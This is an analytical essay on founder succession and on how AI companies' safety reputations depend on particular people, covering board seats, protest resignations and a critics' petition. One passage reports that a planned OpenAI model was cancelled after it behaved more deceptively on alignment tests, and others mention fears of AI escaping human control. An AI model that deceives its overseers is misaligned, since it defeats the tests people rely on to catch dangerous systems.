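People who worry about an organisation's mission usually fear that it will change once the founder leaves. Haveman and Khaire (2004) note that an organisation's identity is more closely tied to its founder than to later managers, and that its strategy often changes after the founder leaves, partly because successors tend to come from outside.

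Research on founders' deaths suggests the opposite for small companies. Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded* describes a study by Minjae Kim and J. Daniel Kim of 33,000 American startups between 1990 and 2015. Startups that lost a founder to an early death were about 24% less likely to change industry or move than similar startups that kept theirs. In recessions, when a change of direction may matter most, they were up to twice as likely to stay as they were.

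The effect of losing a founder may also depend on the founder's experience, but Rice Business gives conflicting accounts of how. In one passage, companies that lost a founder with deep experience in their industry became comparatively more likely to switch industries, perhaps because such founders resist a move. In another, those companies became less likely to change direction, while losing a founder with more general experience had no such effect.

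A safety organisation that loses its founder could suffer from changing too little or too much. Without a founder who can persuade everyone to change course, it might carry on with a research plan that new AI models have made useless. It might also drift into whatever work pays if it no longer has a founder devoted to one field. Moving to another industry is only a rough measure of either problem, since a company can abandon its mission while staying in the same industry.

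### Former chief executives who become chair

A founder who moves from chief executive to board chair no longer runs the company, but sets the board's agenda and has a large say in the new chief executive's pay.

Quigley and Hambrick (2012), in *When the Former CEO Stays On as Board Chair*, studied 181 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2006 at listed American companies that made computers, software or electronics. The former chief executive became or remained chair in 51% of cases, and was still chair a year later in 39%. Quigley and Hambrick tracked each company for up to five years to see how much the new chief executive changed it.

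New chief executives moved less money between activities, sold fewer businesses and replaced fewer senior managers when their predecessors stayed on. The estimates imply that a predecessor who stayed for a full year reduced shifts in spending on advertising, research and overheads by about 24%, and changes in the company's return on assets, up or down, by about 29%.

Successors still bought other companies and hired senior managers about as often as chief executives whose predecessors had left, but they seemed unable to undo their predecessors' work. Harvey Golub, a former head of American Express, said this can happen even when both people mean well, because the successor doesn't want to hurt the predecessor's feelings and the predecessor may resent any change.

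A board that is happy with the company might keep the old chief executive and also want little change, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody held the successor back. Quigley and Hambrick adjusted for past performance, whether the board had forced the old chief executive out, and whether it had hired an outsider. They also found that the same successors made a burst of changes in the year after the predecessor finally left. That is good evidence that the successors had plans they couldn't carry out earlier, although a board might also ask a chair to leave because it wants change.

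Keeping the predecessor did more to prevent large gains than to prevent large losses. Quigley and Hambrick had not predicted this and warn against making too much of it, especially outside fast-moving industries. They suggest that a board confident in its new chief executive should probably part with the old one, or keep them as a consultant for about six months.

The effect was no stronger when the predecessor had founded the company, so the chair's position seems to have been enough to produce it. But founders accounted for only about a quarter of the data, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

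A founder who stays as chair makes old decisions harder to change, whether or not they were good for safety. This can be an advantage for a company with a mission. If the founder had built a strong safety team, a successor would find it harder to cut. But if the founder had promised investors a new model every six months, a more cautious successor would find it harder to slow down.

### Nonprofits that keep their founders

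*Making Founder Successions Work* (Tuomala, Yeh and Milway, 2018), the best-known study of nonprofit founders, was more favourable to letting them stay. Tuomala, Yeh and Milway all worked for or advised the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy to nonprofits. They found 106 founder successions in the tax filings of a random sample of 2,000 American nonprofits, collected 202 more through a survey, and interviewed 49 people.

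Founders kept some role in 45% of the surveyed successions, left completely but on good terms in 31%, and were forced out in 24%. Successions did best when the founder stayed and the new leader came from inside the organisation.

| Outcome | Founder stayed, successor from inside | All other successions |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew faster than in a control group | 47% | 39% |
| Successor lasted more than three years | 73% | 65% |
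| Organisation called the succession successful | 88% | 69% |

These figures are weaker evidence against a clean break than they look, because "all other successions" includes those in which the board forced the founder out. If half of the founders who stayed had inside successors, forced exits would make up about 31% of the comparison group. Suppose 88% of the unforced successions in that group went well, the same rate as in the favoured group. The comparison group's overall success rate would still be 69% if only about 27% of the forced exits went well. Forced exits could therefore account for the whole gap, even if keeping the founder had no benefit.

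The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of keeping the founder from the effect of choosing an inside successor, because the favoured group had both. Tuomala and colleagues report that inside successors were far less likely to fail in their first three years, so the choice of successor may explain much of the result.

The differences in revenue and tenure are also small. If 25 of the 106 successions in the tax filings were in the favoured group, a gap of eight percentage points would be two organisations. Measuring by revenue also makes founders look better, because they are often an organisation's best fundraisers.

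The survey still deserves some weight. Three-quarters of the organisations that kept their founders thought the benefits had justified the complications. Nearly half of those whose founders had left thought the change would have been smoother with the founder's help. The pattern was similar for chief executives who weren't founders but had served more than ten years. In those cases, 87% of organisations reported success when the old leader stayed and 67% when the leader left.

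The nonprofit and company results can both be right. Quigley and Hambrick looked only at former leaders who became board chair, whereas just 13% of the founders in the nonprofit survey joined the board in any role. A founder who prevents change may also make a succession feel calm and help the successor keep the job. That would count as success in the nonprofit study and as a missed opportunity in the company one.

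The role that founders took seems to matter. The survey asked whether the founder had made a positive difference in particular tasks after stepping down.

| Founder's task | As board member | As adviser or consultant | As employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising money | 82% | 96% | 79% |
| Speaking for the organisation | 74% | 92% | 67% |
| Mentoring the successor | 58% | 75% | 80% |
| Setting strategy | 74% | 67% | 36% |
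| Working on programmes | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Advisers did better than board members on every measure in the table except setting strategy. The samples are small (13% of 202 successions is about 26 board members), so a difference of a few points means little. But the overall result fits Quigley and Hambrick's suggestion that a former leader should leave the board and advise for a while.

Founders' own wishes are a poor guide to which arrangement will work. *How Social Entrepreneurs Can Protect Their Mission When They Step Down* reports a survey of 105 founders running businesses with a social purpose. They differed markedly in how they hoped to leave, and some wanted a small role afterwards. The survey recorded only their intentions, so it can't show which of them would make good advisers.

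### Making a continuing role work

Johann Koss, a Norwegian speed skater with four Olympic gold medals, founded Right to Play, a charity that teaches children through games. In 2015 he handed it to Kevin Frey, who ran an MBA programme in Toronto. Frey's business school colleagues told him not to take the job, because Koss would remain on the board and active in the organisation.

Koss and Frey began with a written division of duties, their "Magna Carta", which covered a two-year transition. As Tuomala and Matthews describe in *Founder-to-CEO Transitions* (2016), all staff reported to Frey, while Koss spent his time with funders and influential partners. The two also agreed to take disputes to the board chair, then to the board's personnel committee, and finally to the full board, but no dispute got that far.

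The written agreement didn't change everyone's habits. Staff still brought problems to Koss when he was in the building, and he slipped back into solving them. When the charity moved, it gave the two men offices next to each other, which confused people further. The board chair told Koss to come in less often, and Koss gave up his office.

A written remit matters most for work that both the founder and the successor could claim. At the Oasis Institute, a charity for older people, the founder Marylen Mann became chair and kept having new ideas. She and her successor, Marcia Kerz, agreed that Mann would bring every idea to Kerz before mentioning it to the staff. At an AI company, a similar rule might stop a founder from asking engineers directly for a model that the chief executive had decided to delay.

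When a founder stays on, an end date helps the successor plan. Without one, somebody has to tell the founder to go, and the successor is usually the person least able to do it. At the Drucker Institute, which promotes the ideas of the management writer Peter Drucker, the founding director Rick Wartzman stayed for about a year as a paid adviser with two projects to finish. He gave his office to his successor and came in only once every six to eight weeks. He later took charge of a new centre within the institute, so his involvement did not end with the adviser role.

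The founder should also not be the successor's boss. Wendy Kopp, who founded the teaching charity Teach For America, became its board chair when two successors took over running it. She had wanted to mentor them, but they now answered to her. She concluded that she should not have taken the post, because she risked looking like an overbearing founder whenever she asserted herself.

A founder who can vote on the successor's job can undo all the other protections. On a board of seven that includes the founder, for example, three directors might want to dismiss the new chief executive, who is not a director, for cancelling the founder's favourite project. If the founder votes with them, they win by four to three. If the founder has agreed never to vote on the successor's appointment, pay or dismissal, the vote is tied at three to three and the chief executive stays. Koss remained on Right to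 Play's board, so his agreement with Frey would also have needed this rule for any dispute that reached its last step.

An Anthropic founder who stepped down as chief executive but stayed employed and kept enough shares would still have a vote in Founder LLC. The founder would therefore help choose three of the seven directors who could dismiss the successor. By promising to abstain on those matters, the founders would give up little and make a future chief executive much more independent.

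Tuomala and colleagues argue that the successor should have the final say over whether the founder keeps a role. This is sensible when the founder is an adviser, but it works less well when the founder is supposed to protect a mission, because a successor who wants to abandon the mission would begin by removing the founder. Independent directors could instead have the power to end the role, and would have to hear from both the founder and the successor.

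### Changes of leader at AI safety organisations

Several smaller organisations founded to make AI safe have already changed leaders. Each handled it differently, and none is a clean test.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, has had several chief executives while Yudkowsky remained its best-known thinker. In 2023 its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, became chief executive. Nate Soares, whom he replaced, became president, and Yudkowsky became board chair. Bourgon was promoted from within, as successors were in the most successful nonprofit cases, but he also had a founder as board chair, an arrangement that held back new chief executives at technology companies.

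Within months the institute moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication. Bourgon's predecessors, Yudkowsky and Soares, supported the change, so it doesn't show what would have happened if Bourgon had wanted something they opposed.

In 2021, Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on how to make AI systems trustworthy. He left in 2024 to lead safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the center, took over. The center's team for testing AI models had already become a separate organisation, METR, led by Beth Barnes, so Christiano's departure did not leave it without a leader. When a founder gives part of an organisation its own leader and board, some of the succession is settled before the founder leaves.

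Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Gross, the chief executive, left for Meta a year later, and Sutskever took over the job. Because the company had several founders, it could immediately replace Gross with someone staff and investors already trusted. The change also made the company more dependent on Sutskever, who was its most famous scientist.

Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati started after leaving OpenAI, lost several founders while Murati stayed in charge. In January 2026 its co-founder and chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI with two colleagues, one of them also a co-founder. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* relays a journalist's report, based on two sources, that Thinking Machines had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". OpenAI's Fidji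 Simo said that her company didn't share Murati's concerns and had been working on his return for several weeks.

Accounts differ on whether Zoph was dismissed or was already on his way out. A researcher would have to decide which account to record, and that decision could change their conclusion about the company. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying departures caused by a founder's death.

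Murati replaced Zoph at once with Soumith Chintala. Press reports in 2025 said her vote on the board outweighed those of all the other directors combined. If so, she could settle a dispute with a co-founder quickly, but a co-founder who lost had nobody to appeal to and a strong reason to leave. Her voting power would also make it almost impossible for the board to plan a succession she didn't want.

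### Data that would settle the question

A useful record of founders' exits at AI organisations would include the date, the reason each side gave, where the successor came from, and any role or votes the founder kept. It would also track safety there for several years afterwards. Researchers could record how many safety commitments the organisation weakened or dropped, how many safety researchers left, how many models it delayed, and what share of its computing power went to safety work.

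There are probably too few cases for an ordinary statistical comparison. Suppose that half of AI organisations that keep their founders weaken a safety commitment within three years, and that losing a founder raises this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 93 organisations that lost a founder and 93 that did not, but fewer than 93 such organisations may ever exist.

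Temporary absences would provide more evidence. Becker and Hvide cite research finding that a chief executive's hospital stays of more than 30 days in a year cut a company's operating return by about one percentage point. Founders of AI companies also fall ill, take parental leave and go on sabbatical. Each company makes many decisions about testing and releasing models, so a researcher could compare those made while a founder was away with the rest.

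A founder's absence through illness would be the best kind to study, because a founder can schedule a sabbatical for a quiet period. A researcher would need to know how long the staff tested each model, who asked for more time, and who made the final decision. Outsiders can see when a model comes out, but only the companies have this information, and a regulator could require them to keep it.

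## How far a safety reputation rests on particular people

Outsiders can see who works at an AI company but little of its safety work, so reporters, investors and job applicants judge its safety partly by who joins, stays and leaves. Employing a respected researcher improves the company's own reputation.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear to capture regulators. Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that people like Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it", a judgement based on Albergotti's long experience of weighing corporate claims. That may well be right, but it is a judgement of character, and sincere people can still build something dangerous.

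A safety reputation can also influence where staff choose to work. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to reporter.gr, a Greek site citing The Wall Street Journal. Coxon quit Anthropic four months later.

### Signals that are expensive to fake

Economists call an act a costly signal when it would burden a bluffer more than an honest person. A ten-year guarantee on a fridge is an example, because the maker of a bad fridge would have to pay for far more repairs than the maker of a good one. The guarantee therefore gives buyers information that an advertisement doesn't. Spending a lot of money isn't enough to make an act a costly signal, since a careless AI company could buy $10 million of advertising about its caution as easily as a careful one.

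A company gives up little by appointing a safety expert to its board if the other directors can outvote the expert. It gives up much more by letting an outside body stop a release, unless it would have stopped the release anyway.

### Paul Christiano's seat at OpenAI

Paul Christiano has one of the strongest reputations in AI safety. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. There he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and was one of Anthropic's first trustees.

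In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. Its announcement lists his work for OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center and the government, but leaves out his time as an Anthropic trustee.

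Christiano is still a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusals leave him free to act on OpenAI's committee and protect the center from a conflict of interest, but they also mean he cannot help it evaluate any other company's models.

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular". He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but warned that these figures were subjective. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could greatly reduce it if the company did what the situation required.

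TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* treated Christiano's appointment partly as a signal to the outside world. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* led with his criticism of the company. That criticism arguably makes the appointment better evidence of a commitment to safety, since a company that only wanted a famous name could have chosen someone less critical. But Christiano has only one vote among the Foundation's eleven directors.

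### How much an appointment should change anyone's mind

In an example with invented numbers, 50 of 100 AI companies would obey their overseers even when doing so hurt the company, and the other 50 only want to look as if they would. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second appoint a respected critic, companies that would obey make 30 of the 50 appointments. An outsider who knows only that a company made such an appointment should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it would obey from 50% to 60%.

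Suppose companies can sign a contract that allows an outside body to stop a release, and they can't cancel it alone. Of 100 companies, 50 would obey an order to stop and 50 wouldn't. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second sign, 25 of the 30 signatories would obey. A signature therefore raises the chance that a company would obey from 50% to 83%.

| Outsider's starting belief that the company would obey | After the appointment | After the binding contract |
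|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 56% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 80% | 86% | 95% |

Signing the contract is much better evidence that a company would obey than appointing a critic is, because companies that are only pretending so rarely sign. This is true even though companies that would obey sign the contract less often than they appoint a critic. The appointment barely changes a sceptic's mind. A second appointment would probably add less than the first, since a company that has seen the press welcome one famous hire has an obvious reason to make another.

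OpenAI's 2025 agreement with two state attorneys general is more like the contract than Christiano's seat is, because OpenAI can't drop the terms unless the attorneys general agree. But OpenAI needed their consent to restructure, so a company that didn't care about safety might have signed too. The agreement therefore restrains OpenAI but is little evidence of its character.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

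On September 8, 2026, Coxon wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 115 million views. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon had left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested.

The lost shares make it hard to dismiss the post as marketing for Anthropic. Coxon kept shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company more harshly, accusing its staff of not having "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to Fortune (2026). His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that he was right, because people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

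His complaint about Anthropic was also milder than many of the post's readers may have thought. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would have to, because anyone under pressure to race ends up cutting corners. Some coverage overstated the weight of his testimony. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, correctly divided his three years of research between the two companies, but Fortune ran the article under a headline that attributed all three to Anthropic.

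Neither company commented immediately. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied, speaking personally, that he agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

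On September 12, four days after the resignation, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems, at the same level as its employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but did not explicitly commit xAI to the idea, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). Amodei's and Altman's promises meant more than Musk's agreement because outsiders can later find out whether the evaluators got access.

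A resignation meant as an accusation can still help a company look serious about safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes the companies as using Coxon's post to show off their caution when they needed investors' money. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Both replies are accurate, but they don't rule out the commercial motive.

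### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson was better placed than Coxon to describe how one company handles safety. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, oversaw the safety reports for 12 major models and helped draft the document that sets out when a model is too risky to release. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that OpenAI was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thought necessary, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

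OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then strengthens its safeguards. Robinson argued that this guarantees regular failures, which get worse as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slower planning and several layers of backup. He thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies, as the former OpenAI director Helen Toner also argues.

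OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* recounts that on September 28 OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on alignment tests and behaved more deceptively. The cancellation supports OpenAI's reply, because dropping a planned product is expensive. But Robinson could fairly answer that finding such a problem so late is the trial and error he objected to.

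He also acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he insisted that he alone decided to speak. Hiring the firm doesn't weaken the argument, but it helps explain why the public heard it. Another employee with the same worries and no publicist might have left unnoticed.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, then published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* on October 8, urging other safety-minded staff to quit. If many do, resignations will become less useful for comparing companies, because people who think nobody should work at any leading lab would leave even the most careful one. Directors and regulators would also lose some of the insiders most likely to warn them.

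### The MisAnthropic Statement

The broadest attack on Anthropic's reputation came from outside the company, when a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, announced that it had joined them.

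At least 80 people had signed the petition at the start, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and the Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatories by November 24. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the mathematician Peter Scholze and the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National.

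The list relies on famous names much as OpenAI's announcement about Christiano did. Most of these people give up almost nothing by signing, and few of them have seen Anthropic's work from the inside. Some lead other AI companies. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs River AI.

The signatories also disagree about what AI companies should do. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) singles out Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also signed, wants development to stop. Their agreement doesn't show that the charge is sound, because they may have signed for opposite reasons, Soares because Anthropic builds dangerous systems and Verdon because it lobbies for rules on everybody's systems.

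The charges deserve more attention than the names, because anyone can check some of them. In February 2026, Anthropic did loosen its rule on pausing. Its prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York that would have regulated AI. The company's letters to legislators, if published, would be better evidence on that allegation than signatures are.

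A different criticism is that Anthropic built its reputation on the wrong dangers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that the company has always concentrated on future catastrophes and paid too little attention to harm from today's chatbots, which criminals have used for fraud and malware. Christiano's expertise is in the catastrophes, so even many more people like him would not reassure someone who shares that view.

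### What people's moves leave out

Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano all published their views within about two days in September, and all three thought the danger was grave. Coxon left, Hubinger stayed and Christiano joined. They differed less about the risk than about where they could do some good, so an outsider would have been wrong to take Hubinger's decision to stay or Christiano's decision to join as a sign of confidence.

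The number of safety researchers who resign in protest also depends on whom a company hired. A company that never hired anyone worried about safety would have no such resignations. If a company employs 200 safety researchers and 5% of them resign in protest each year, it will have ten such resignations a year. A company that employs ten and loses 30% of them this way will have only three, although it is losing its researchers at six times the rate.

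Employees' silence is also hard to interpret. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including 533 at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support ways to slow automated AI development. Amodei signed it, so signing was hardly rebellious, yet 267 signatories withheld their names. Presumably many more employees had similar worries but didn't sign.

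Some people who leave have a financial reason to stay quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, was prepared to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth rather than promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who accepted those terms would have seemed satisfied with the company. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, it said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but outsiders can't tell whether that was the only reason.

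The same person can also strengthen the safety reputations of rival companies. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and to Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines, the following February, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Anyone judging companies by the names on their staff would have rated Anthropic higher that August and lower six months later, even if its safety work had not changed. Christiano has now helped to oversee both Anthropic and OpenAI, so his name can't help anyone choose between them.

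Christiano's reputation may even help companies he has never worked for. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti quotes, agrees that Anthropic's employees are sincere but thinks their sincerity makes matters worse. Shapira argues that if people who understand the danger are building AI anyway, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

### Measuring the dependence

Nobody has a good measure of how much outsiders rely on particular names. Anthropic's share sale offers a hint, because investors paid more than the company had first asked, ten weeks after Coxon's resignation and a day after the coalition's statement. They may have thought the critics were wrong, or equally that a worse reputation for safety wouldn't reduce sales, in which case the price isn't evidence about trust.

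Public companies routinely warn that losing key people could hurt the business. These warnings are little help in judging how much a company depends on those people, because nearly every company includes one and few estimate the damage.

Hiring records would be more useful. Anthropic could compare the rate at which researchers accepted its job offers in the month before Coxon's post and the month after. If the rate fell from 80% to 60% while rates at other AI companies held steady, the resignation would be a likely cause. But Amodei made his promises only four days later, so the two effects would be hard to separate. Pollsters could avoid this problem by telling a random half of their respondents that Christiano had joined OpenAI's board, then asking all of them how much they trusted the company to delay a dangerous model.

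### What outsiders could check instead

Christiano asked people to judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders could begin with the promise of access for evaluators, and ask when the evaluators started, who chose them, which systems they can use and whether they may publish a finding the company dislikes. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* found it unclear how far the companies would go. Outsiders would still have to trust some people, because somebody has to judge whether the evaluators are any good, but two groups of evaluators can check each other's work.

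Commitments are easier to track. Anyone can keep a dated list of a company's safety promises and record which ones it kept, weakened or dropped, and whether it announced each change before or after the change mattered. The same list could show how long the company took to disclose each accident. It would have shown Anthropic's change of February 2026 regardless of who worked there.

Departures would also be more informative if people had to explain them. A company listed in the United States must disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies, and must publish any letter the director wrote about it. This rule now covers Anthropic's directors, but not the trustees who choose most of them or Christiano's seat at the OpenAI Foundation. The trustees and the Foundation could adopt it voluntarily. If Christiano then resigned in protest, OpenAI would have to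 publish the reasons.
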